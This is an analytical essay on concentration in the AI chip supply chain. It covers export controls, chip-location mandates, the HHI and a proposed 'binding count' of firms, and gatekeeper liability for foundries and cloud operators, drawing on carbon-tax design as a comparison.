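# Concentration in the AI hardware supply chain and where to place controls

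## How an AI chip gets made and sold, and where a rule can attach

The AI hardware supply chain is the series of industries that turns circuit designs, silicon and factory equipment into the computing power that AI systems run on. Its main product is the accelerator, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. The most common accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Data centres hold thousands of accelerators, which AI developers sometimes buy but more often rent time on.

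Governments pay attention to the AI chip supply chain because certain steps have only one, two or three suppliers. The United States already uses this concentration to limit what Chinese companies can buy, and researchers on AI governance have proposed other uses, such as finding out who trains very large models. Any such rule has to name the companies it covers, and the government needs some power over them. The rule's effect also depends on where else buyers could go.

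### From a design file to an hour of computing time

Each step in the supply chain is a layer with its own firms. Layers nearer the tools and materials are called upstream, and layers nearer the users of the computing power are called downstream. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU, from the generation launched in 2024, passes through every layer.

Nvidia designs the chip and passes the design, as a file, to other companies to manufacture. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out, simulate and check a circuit before it is built. Synopsys and Cadence are the main vendors of this software. Chip designers also license finished blocks of circuitry from companies such as Arm and fit them into their own layouts.

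The file goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, in this case TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry builds the circuits on a disc of silicon in a long series of steps. In the most demanding of these, a lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the disc. Leading-edge chips, made on the most advanced processes of their time, need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells machines that use it.

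Processor dies cut from the wafer would sit idle much of the time without fast memory beside them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins dies and stacks into one accelerator. TSMC does much of this itself, while specialists such as ASE and Amkor, known as outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), assemble and test chips for hire.

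A server builder mounts the accelerators in racks with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia describes a Blackwell rack that connects 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled unit. Switches, which route data between machines, connect many racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one job. The cloud operator installs all this in a data centre and sells access by the hour, so the customer uses the hardware without receiving it. Some operators are hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run data centres at very large scale. Others are neoclouds, smaller firms that mostly rent out accelerators.

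Google and a few other large buyers design accelerators for their own data centres. This takes Nvidia out of the supply chain for those chips, but they still need a leading-edge foundry and usually the same memory makers.

### Why some layers have so few firms

Cost explains much of the concentration in chipmaking. If a plant costs F to build and makes Q chips over its life, its owner must recover F/Q on each chip, on top of the cost of silicon and labour. A hypothetical $20 billion plant that makes ten million chips must recover $2,000 on each, while a rival with the same plant and two million chips must recover $10,000. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, an OECD paper, reports that real plants take years to build and that only firms with very large scale earn a satisfactory return on them. Designing a new chip also takes thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions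 of dollars, and the leading designers face that cost repeatedly because they replace their accelerators every year or two.

Money alone is not enough to compete at the leading edge. Nikon and Canon both make lithography machines, but neither has brought EUV to market. ASML spent decades and billions of dollars developing its EUV machine, which depends on a network of specialized suppliers. ASML has bought into some of them, acquiring a maker of light sources and taking a 24.9% stake in the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. A newcomer would have to reproduce the suppliers as well as the machine. Intel had long experience and plenty of money but still fell behind TSMC in manufacturing, although the OECD reports that it has begun large-scale production of very advanced chips in the United States after spending $32 billion.

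Customers also find it hard to switch suppliers. Nvidia built a software environment called CUDA around its GPUs, and so much AI code now depends on CUDA that a rival has to persuade customers to change their software along with their chips. The OECD cites this as one reason AMD, Nvidia's nearest competitor in GPUs, has struggled to catch up. Chip design software is also hard to switch. Its vendors develop it together with the design kits that foundries issue for their own processes, so a designer who changes tools or foundry has to redo a lot of work.

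These barriers probably differ in how long they last. A government willing to lose money can pay for a plant. A buyer as large as Google can write its own software and do without CUDA. Know-how looks slowest to replace, and lithography and leading-edge manufacturing depend on it most.

### The argument that computing power is governable

The best-known case for acting on this supply chain is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argue that computing power, or "compute", is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few firms make it.

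Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size. For example, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling. A load like that requires a large building and a power contract. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one person's work is unavailable for anyone else's. A published algorithm has neither feature; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. Finally, chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, which nobody can do with talent.

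The authors rate each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

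Sastry and colleagues call concentration a key factor that enhances the other three, but they support this with market shares that are already out of date and say little about how it does so. An aerial view of a data centre may not reveal whether it holds accelerators, but the order books of a few sellers show where large numbers of them went. Refusing a buyer achieves little if twenty other companies would serve him, but a good deal if only two would and both have to refuse. The shipment figures of a few designers also add up to nearly the world total. Because entering the market is so difficult, a refused buyer cannot count on a new seller appearing next year.

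In the column for trained models, the authors rate concentration high because few organisations produce the leading models. But a copy of a model is hard to detect and measure. Concentration helps a regulator who already has something physical to find and count, but it is not enough on its own.

Concentration differs from the other properties because it depends on the market. Accelerators will be bulky in large numbers, power-hungry and easy to count whoever makes them, but the paper accepts that the number of companies making them could change. The paper also lists as a risk of its own proposal that controls give buyers a reason to evade them or build up separate suppliers, so a rule that relies on concentration may reduce it.

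Excludability is also limited, because the power to exclude belongs to whoever has the chip. Once Nvidia has sold a GPU to a cloud operator, the operator decides who runs what on it, and a rule that binds only Nvidia affects that decision indirectly, if at all.

### What a government can require of a firm

Controls on firms in the chain come in several kinds, and they ask quite different things of the company and of the state.

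A hardware mandate is a legal duty on a manufacturer to build a given function into its product. The nearest current example is a proposal, the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to catch. Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials could tell whether the chips had been diverted (moved to an unauthorised buyer or country). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one candidate, a timed signal. A server at a known place contacts the chip, and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers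 about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

The bill would also accept periodic on-site audits as a mechanism, so the department could comply without changing any chips. It would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. The Senate put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, and Congress was still considering it on 3 December 2026, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to run its own location tool, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, but this is a company policy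 that Nvidia can drop.

A licence requirement makes a sale illegal until an official approves it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes US export controls, has long required a licence to sell advanced accelerators to China. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* kept that requirement but replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200. The conditions include a cap on volume and tests by an outside laboratory. The strictness of a licensing system therefore depends largely on review policy, which an administration can quickly tighten or loosen.

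A duty to check customers makes the seller do part of the investigation. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Exporters have to find out whether that applies. They must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not cooperate, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A cautious exporter may therefore find it easiest to turn the customer away.

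A reporting duty produces only information. The November rule also includes one. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Controls that require less of the manufacturer require more of the state. Reporting requires little of a company but prevents nothing unless someone reads the reports and acts. Licensing needs officials who can judge every application. A function built into the chip stays with it through any number of resales and needs no official at the point of sale, but engineers have to design it well in advance, and chips sold before the mandate may lack it.

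### Reaching a firm in another country

These duties have little effect on a company that the government cannot punish. Congress can bind Nvidia directly because it is American, but TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix are foreign. The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim extraterritorial power over foreign-made goods because its technology went into making them.

BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* brings a foreign-made item under US export law if the item is the direct product of specified technology or software. It also covers an item made in a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or that has a "major component" which is. This second route is broader because *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and BIS treats equipment used in any production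 stage as essential. A single inspection machine made with the specified US technology or software can therefore bring a plant's entire output under the rules.

A product within range does not necessarily need a licence. The section is a collection of separate rules, each covering a specific input technology, type of product and destination or user, as a BIS table from December 2024 shows. Suppose a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that face special licensing requirements, orders chips from a foundry in Taiwan. Neither company is American and the chips never enter the United States, but they can fall under US law because the foundry's plant contains the relevant equipment. If the product and the buyer match one of the rules, the foundry must get a licence from Washington before it delivers. BIS imposed this requirement in October 2023 for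 thirteen Chinese entities that worked on advanced chips; *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, relays the notice to their foundries. A foundry that shipped without a licence would risk losing the American machines, software and customers it depends on.

The effects reach companies in other countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, November 2026) describes worries at Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms after BIS cut back a fast route they had used to handle orders from chip designers in third countries. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell firms.

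The rule would not cover a plant that contained no American technology, and for some goods Washington would rather have its allies act under their own laws. The MATCH Act, also in the Senate's defence bill, would require allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Rented computing time is a harder case because the rule covers goods, and a cloud operator's customer receives none. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that for several years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best accelerators appeared free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, but with the November rule it took the position that much of this business had been illegal since 2023. *US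 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) reads the rule as a claim to new authority over foreign companies, and notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a statute granting such power, apparently believing it needed one. Nvidia now says it supports legislation to remove any doubt about that authority.

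## Counting the firms that a rule must bind

A government that wants to regulate one layer of the chip supply chain needs to know how many firms a rule must bind, and how much of the layer would escape if the rule bound only those firms. The standard economic measure of concentration, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves out much of what a regulator writing a control would need.

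### The index that merger authorities use

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. With shares written as fractions,

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

where s₁ is the share of firm 1 and N is the number of firms. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000. Four equal firms score 10,000 × 4 × 0.25², or 2,500. Squaring gives the big firms nearly all the weight, so a firm with half the market adds 2,500 points and a firm with 1 percent adds one.

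Dividing 10,000 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index gives the effective number of firms, which is easier to interpret than the index itself. It is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market that scores 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms, however many firms it actually has. Since 2023, the US merger guidelines have treated markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which corresponds to fewer than about 5.6 effective firms.

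Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole chain behind AI, from minerals to models, with values as of July 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the scores for the hardware layers gives these effective numbers:

| Layer | HHI | Effective number of firms | Leading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 | 63% (top three) |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | 74% (top three) |
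| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | about 57% (top firm) |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | 90% (TSMC) |
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | 100% (ASML) |

Akimitsu's main conclusion is that concentration rises as one goes upstream. That holds for the two ends of the chain, but not throughout the middle, where design software comes well before packaging and scores a quarter as much. The scores for minerals, at the far upstream end, are also not quite comparable with the rest (gallium scores 9,804), because they measure concentration among countries instead of firms, and one country can contain many producers.

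The paper treats its scores as lower bounds. Where a source groups small firms as "others", Akimitsu keeps them in the market total but does not square their combined share, in effect assuming that they are all tiny. This makes little difference in packaging, where TSMC's 90 percent share alone gives 8,100 and a single rival with the other 10 percent would raise the score to only 8,200.

The quality of the shares matters more, and Akimitsu grades each figure. A "measured" value comes from an official count, a "derived" value is calculated from measured parts, a "modeled" value is a documented estimate, and a "proxy" is a stand-in with a known gap. The cloud figure is a proxy because it uses companies' cloud revenue in place of their installed computing capacity, and that revenue includes many services unrelated to AI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that five hyperscalers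 held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Some other inputs look weaker than the table suggests. The 90 percent figure for packaging is a share of CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging technology, so it may miss rival methods. For leading-edge chipmaking, the paper gives only a national share, 92 percent for Taiwan. It cites a 2021 report for that number, although a note describes all the chip figures as 2025 data. The paper has no index for leading-edge chipmaking or accelerators, the two layers that American export controls rely on most. The indices are good enough to distinguish a market of seven firms from a market of one, but probably not to rank two layers with similar scores.

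### The binding count

What a regulator needs is a count of actual firms. Rank a layer's firms from largest to smallest and choose the share q of the layer's output that the rule has to cover. The binding count is then

n(q) = the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k ≥ q

In a hypothetical market, nine firms have shares of 50, 25, 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 percent. The HHI is 3,284, or about three effective firms. A regulator must bind the three largest firms, which together hold 85 percent, to cover at least 80 percent of the market. Covering 95 percent takes five firms, and covering 99 percent takes eight.

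A market of three equal firms has almost the same index, 3,333, but its n(99%) is 3. The two scores are close because small firms add so little to the index. Deleting the three smallest firms from the invented market's sum would change its score by three points. This is why Akimitsu can safely leave the small firms unsquared, but it also makes the index a poor guide to how complete a control would be.

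High-bandwidth memory resembles the market of three equal firms. Akimitsu's paper does not list all the shares, but 57, 22 and 21 percent would produce exactly the score of 4,174. With those shares, the top two firms would hold 79 percent, so a regulator who wants to cover 80 percent would have to bind all three and would then cover the whole market.

Contract chipmaking has a long tail of small firms. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives the revenue of the ten largest foundries for the second quarter of 2026. TSMC had 72.5 percent of the market, Samsung 5.9, the Chinese company SMIC 5.4, UMC of Taiwan 3.9 and the American GlobalFoundries 3.2. Summing the squares of all ten shares gives an HHI of roughly 5,350, or 1.9 effective firms. A rule would have to bind three firms to cover 80 percent of the market, five to cover 90 percent and nine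 to cover 95 percent. The ten largest together hold only 96.5 percent, so covering 99 percent would require binding foundries too small for the list.

### What a refused buyer can still do

Merger authorities look at concentration mainly because they worry about prices, so they can largely ignore five small rivals that together hold 5 percent of the market and cannot expand. A regulator trying to stop a purchase cannot ignore them, because a buyer refused by the large sellers needs only one small seller and may be willing to pay several times the usual price and wait longer. How much this matters depends on the size of the order. A small seller can easily supply a few hundred accelerators but perhaps not a hundred thousand.

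Akimitsu formally sets out another reason why price is a poor guide to power over cheap inputs. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would add only 0.9 percent to that cost, but a refusal to deliver would stop production once stocks ran out. A firm can therefore have little influence over what chips cost and still be able to halt their production.

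### Uncovered capacity

A percentage also conceals how much hardware is at stake. Uncovered capacity is the amount of computing power, in absolute terms, that comes from firms a rule does not bind. If T is the total and c the share that the rule covers,

U = (1 − c) × T

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. A rule that covered 98 percent of this total would still miss more than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

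That was the size of the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records in June 2025. The maximum has risen quickly since, to about 760,000 in May 2026, but many large sites are still smaller than 300,000. Meta's site at Jeffersonville, for example, had about 200,000 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later.

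A rule that covers a fixed 98 percent of capacity leaves more uncovered every year as the total grows. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later analysis from Epoch AI, used a world total of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026, and 2 percent of that is 404,000. To keep uncovered capacity at 300,000, the regulator would have had to raise coverage to 98.5 percent. A supplier outside the rule can also grow while losing market share. SMIC's revenue rose 16 percent in 2025, yet its share of the foundry market fell from 5.7 to 5.3 percent because TSMC grew faster, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Most of what SMIC sells has little to do with AI, but the same could happen to a maker of accelerators.

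It therefore makes more sense to start with the amount of uncovered computing power that would be tolerable, U*, and calculate the share to cover from it, q = 1 − U*/T. Suppose T is 20 million H100-equivalents in the invented market above. Binding the top three firms leaves 3 million uncovered, binding five leaves 1 million, and binding eight leaves 200,000. Binding three could be enough for a rule meant to collect industry statistics. A rule meant to prevent any unreported training run on 300,000 H100-equivalents would need to bind all eight, at least if the uncovered chips could end up in one place.

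That last condition limits the argument. Large training runs need fast connections between machines, so chips from several small sellers, spread over many owners and countries, do not form a cluster. The 300,000 uncovered H100-equivalents are therefore the most that anyone could assemble. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's Ascend chips, gives some idea of scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in November 2026 that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest site in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for July, Horinger has about 77,000.

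The total is also too uncertain for a calculation to the nearest percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for individual estimates, most of which span about a factor of two. A 10 percent error in the 15 million would be 1.5 million, five times the 2 percent in question. The total covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out smaller ones, including some that a regulator might most want to know about. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak computing speed, so they can overstate the performance of chips with slow memory. A government that set its coverage target from public estimates would not know whether it had met the target.

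Market shares usually describe sales in a given period, so they also leave out the chips sold earlier that are still in use. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If that continued, total capacity would also roughly double in nine months, and a mandate on all new chips would by then cover about half of the world's capacity. That is fast coverage, but the older chips would still provide as much computing power as on the day the mandate began, and this amount would shrink only as they wore out. For a mandate that began in the spring of 2026, it would be more than 20 million H100-equivalents.

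### Firms that the regulator cannot reach

A binding count assumes that the regulator can bind every firm on its list. In the foundry market, the third firm on that list is SMIC. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, calculated from TrendForce data that the three big Chinese foundries (SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip) had 8.5 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. A government that cannot make those three comply can cover at most 91.5 percent of the market. It can still reach 80 percent with three firms by replacing SMIC with UMC, but it cannot reach 95 percent, so n(95%) does not exist.

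So the count should include only firms that the rule can reach, and deciding which firms those are takes some judgement. The US government may claim authority over a Chinese plant under the foreign direct product rule, but the company may not obey, especially if most of its customers are Chinese.

Counting governments also helps. Akimitsu finds that developers of leading AI models score about 490 when each firm counts separately, which is around twenty effective firms. Grouped by country, the same layer scores about 5,500, or fewer than two effective countries, although the 2026 data behind that figure cover only 23 models. Binding twenty firms is a lot of work for one regulator, but if nearly all of them are in the United States and China, an agreement between those two governments could cover them. In lithography there is only one firm to bind, but any government other than the Dutch would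 have to persuade a foreign state.

Akimitsu concludes that antitrust has the least reach over the most concentrated layers because foreign companies or states control them. This applies to an American merger authority. Their own governments can regulate ASML and TSMC directly, and a regulator working with those governments would find these layers easier to cover than cloud computing.

### How long a count stays true

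Market shares sometimes change quickly. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Evertiq's yearly figures, and reached 72.5 percent in mid-2026. A hardware mandate may take years to write and design, so the regulator has to guess how many firms the rule will need to bind when it takes effect. The index doesn't measure how long a newcomer would need to enter the market, so the regulator can't use it to make that guess.

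Gallium and EUV lithography both score close to 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but gallium's concentration looks easier to reduce. ASML's lead in EUV took decades to build. Gallium is a trace by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and China makes about 99 percent of the basic grade. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing alumina and zinc operations could yield five times the current world output of gallium with extra recovery equipment and no new mines.

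Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. China then put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Companies have since announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. These projects are only announcements, and China, with 99 percent of the market, can still undercut them. But its export controls gave other companies a reason to enter the market, so its near-monopoly may last only as long as it keeps selling.

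### TSMC's share depends on the market

All of these calculations need a denominator, and the choice can change the answer more than several years of competition would. In 2026 different analysts gave TSMC anything from under half of its market to nearly three quarters:

| Source | What the total includes | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, forecast for 2026 | Foundries, firms that make their own non-memory chips, packaging and test firms, photomask makers | 44% |
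| TrendForce, second quarter of 2026 | Foundries | 72.5% |
| Counterpoint Research, second quarter of 2026 | "Pure" foundries | 73% |

The market research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint measure nearly the same market, and their figures are almost identical. IDC, another research firm, is the outlier because it measures a broader market, Foundry 2.0, which includes companies such as Intel and Texas Instruments that manufacture their own designs (Zeng, 2026, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*). TSMC's sales are about the same under either definition. Four quarters at its second-quarter foundry revenue of $40.2 billion would total $161 billion, or 45 percent of IDC's $360 billion.

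In the broad market, squaring TSMC's share alone gives an index of at least 1,936, or at most 5.2 effective firms. That minimum is barely above the American threshold for high concentration. With TSMC's share at 72.5 percent, the index is at least 5,256, or at most 1.9 effective firms.

Neither market is the right one for a rule about AI chips. Much foundry revenue comes from power-management chips, display drivers and other parts made on older processes, which cannot replace the processor in an accelerator. Of the ten foundries in its ranking, TrendForce mentions work at the 5/4-nanometre generation or beyond only for TSMC and Samsung. Counting just those two, TSMC would have 92.5 percent of their combined revenue. This crude estimate uses each company's total revenue, including phone chips and older products, so TSMC's actual share of AI dies could be higher or lower. Samsung has won some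 of this work, including Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU accelerator.

A regulator needs to measure a rule's coverage against the total computing power of all accelerators that could do the work the rule covers, whoever and wherever their makers are. At an upstream layer, the total is the output that goes into those accelerators. For a foundry, this means AI dies, weighted by the performance of the chips they end up in. The total should include makers beyond the regulator's reach, even though the rule cannot bind them, because leaving them out would make coverage look complete when it is not.

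Revenue is a poor substitute for production counts because it moves with prices. Evertiq reported that TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, but its revenue rose 2 percent. The foundries know how many dies they make for each customer, so requiring a handful of them to report those numbers would give a government a better count than any published market share.

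## Early or late in the chain: few firms against distance from the conduct

A government would find it easiest to regulate the layer with the lowest binding count, but the firms there usually know little about who ends up using the computing power.

Suppose the government wants to stop a particular group from training a large AI model. TSMC knows which company sent the chip design and how many dies TSMC delivered. Nvidia knows who bought the accelerators from it, often a server builder or a cloud company. The server builder knows a delivery address. The cloud operator knows the name the tenant gave, how many chips the tenant rents, and for how long. Only the tenant knows what the model is for. Firms closer to the conduct can find out more about it, but there are more of them.

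Downstream firms are also easier to replace. A company that rents out a few racks of accelerators needs only some money, a lease and a power contract, and if the authorities close it, the owners can register another under a new name or in another country. A regulator's list of small cloud firms will therefore be out of date within months, while a list of foundries can last a decade with few changes.

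Some companies don't fit on a line from early to late. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats the chain as a network in which "upstream" and "downstream" are relative terms, some links have no clear direction, and some paths form loops. Google trains its own models on the accelerators it designs, so a rule on Google as a chip designer would reach a firm that can see the final use. Nvidia is further from the final use of the accelerators it sells to outside customers.

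### Kraakman's conditions

Lawyers know this problem from cases of fraud, where the accountant who could have stopped a dishonest client is easier to find than the money. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it. He used the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which amount to the following:

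1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers, who have to put up with the gatekeeper's questions and sometimes with its refusals.

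The third condition matters most for the chip supply chain. If a wrongdoer can take his business to a gatekeeper who will not cooperate, the duty merely sends him there. The binding count is relevant here because the regulator needs to bind every firm that could serve the wrongdoer at the scale he wants. The words "and will" add a second requirement, that those firms be willing to act, since a bound firm may still prefer to ignore misconduct.

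Whether a foundry meets the conditions depends on the misconduct. The first case is a banned company that wants its own leading-edge AI chips made. Its home government may well protect it, so penalties on the company itself do little. The foundry earns money on every wafer and, without a legal duty, has no strong reason to ask who is behind an order. It holds the design file, so it can check what kind of chip it is making for a small fraction of the order's value, although a shell company can still hide the real customer. There are few alternative foundries, but a customer whom TSMC and Samsung both refuse can try SMIC, which the United States can't count on to comply. The third condition therefore holds only to the extent that SMIC's chips are scarcer or worse.

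If someone trains a forbidden model on Nvidia accelerators that a cloud company bought legally, TSMC will have finished its work on those chips months earlier. It has no dealings with the user, and it could have kept the chips from him only by refusing to make them for Nvidia, which would have denied them to every other customer too. TSMC therefore fails the third and fourth conditions completely.

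A small cloud firm has the opposite strengths. It deals with its users every day and can cut off their access. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip receives only very low-level instructions, which reveal little about their purpose, but that an operator already records each customer's computing use for billing. Network traffic can also help distinguish uses, because a cluster that serves a finished model to the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. So the fourth condition looks achievable, if the firm can afford the staff.

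The third condition fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates refusal of service by cloud companies as a control governments could use today, but the main limitation of refusing service is that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries. It also does not affect computers that users own.

A small firm may also be unwilling to help. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A bank's auditor is paid about the same whether or not the bank cheats. But a cloud firm that gets most of its revenue from one suspicious tenant would go out of business if it turned that tenant away. Larger firms may be better candidates, since the owner of a shell company loses very little when it closes. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable*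 cites many analyses suggesting that big corporations are easier to govern, because the public sees more of what they do and they have more to lose.

Kraakman's gatekeepers also do different jobs, which Zittrain describes as those of bouncer, chaperone and whistleblower. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as a foundry can when a customer is on a list. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client and can watch and influence what the client does. Cloud operators are the only firms in the chain well placed to do this. A whistleblower reports what it notices, and firms at nearly any layer can do that for their own sales.

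The law can also discourage a gatekeeper from checking what its customers do. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases of the 1990s about messages that customers had posted on online services. CompuServe escaped liability in the first case, where the court thought that it did not screen customers' uploads. In the second, the court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it did screen messages. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might choose to screen less as a result, and Congress overrode the decision in 1996. A cloud law that punishes only operators who knew about a forbidden training run would give them the same reason not to look. The export rule of November 2026 partly avoids this problem by presuming that an exporter knew if the data centre would not cooperate.

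*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) sets a stricter test than Kraakman's list: gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the direct liability of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing at lower cost than other arrangements would, which is very hard to show. For chips, the answer probably depends on the target. Washington can do little to a foreign military laboratory directly, so there are few alternatives to a duty on its suppliers. An American AI developer is within reach of US courts and has assets they can seize, so regulating it directly may cost less than making its suppliers monitor it.

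### The carbon-tax count

Tax economists have calculated in detail how many firms a rule must bind at different points in a supply chain. Burning fossil fuel accounted for about 80 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions in 2006, and much of it happens in car engines, home boilers and other places that no tax office could visit. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, calculated that the government could accurately tax that 80 percent by collecting at fewer than 3,000 points upstream.

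| Fuel | Where to collect | Number | Alternative | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | Refineries | 146 | Registered motor vehicles | 247 million |
| Natural gas | Largest well operators | 500 | Individual wells | almost 450,000 |
| Coal | Mines | 1,438 | Coal-fired generating units | 1,470 |

The three preferred options add up to 2,084 collection points, and importers need some more. The 500 gas operators produced more than 93 percent of the country's gas.

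The coal row shows that moving upstream does not always leave fewer sites to regulate, since there are about as many coal mines as coal power units. Metcalf and Weisbach chose mines because some coal goes to industry instead of power stations, and because mines also release methane, which they wanted to tax at the same place. For each fuel, they looked for the easiest point to tax between extraction and use. For oil, that is the refinery, in the middle of the chain. Advanced packaging is more concentrated than the design software upstream of it, which suggests that the chip chain can also be most concentrated in the middle.

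Their case also shows how the number of taxed sources grows with coverage. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* says coverage could reach close to 90 percent at a modest extra cost. *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), a report in favour of such a tax, gives about 2,300 sources for 80 percent and about 6,000 for nearly 90. The last 3,700 sources therefore add less than ten percentage points. A tax authority can reasonably leave some sources out, because an untaxed ton of carbon does no more harm than a taxed one. A chip regulator may have less freedom to do so, since the buyers it most wants to stop will look for whichever sellers it left out.

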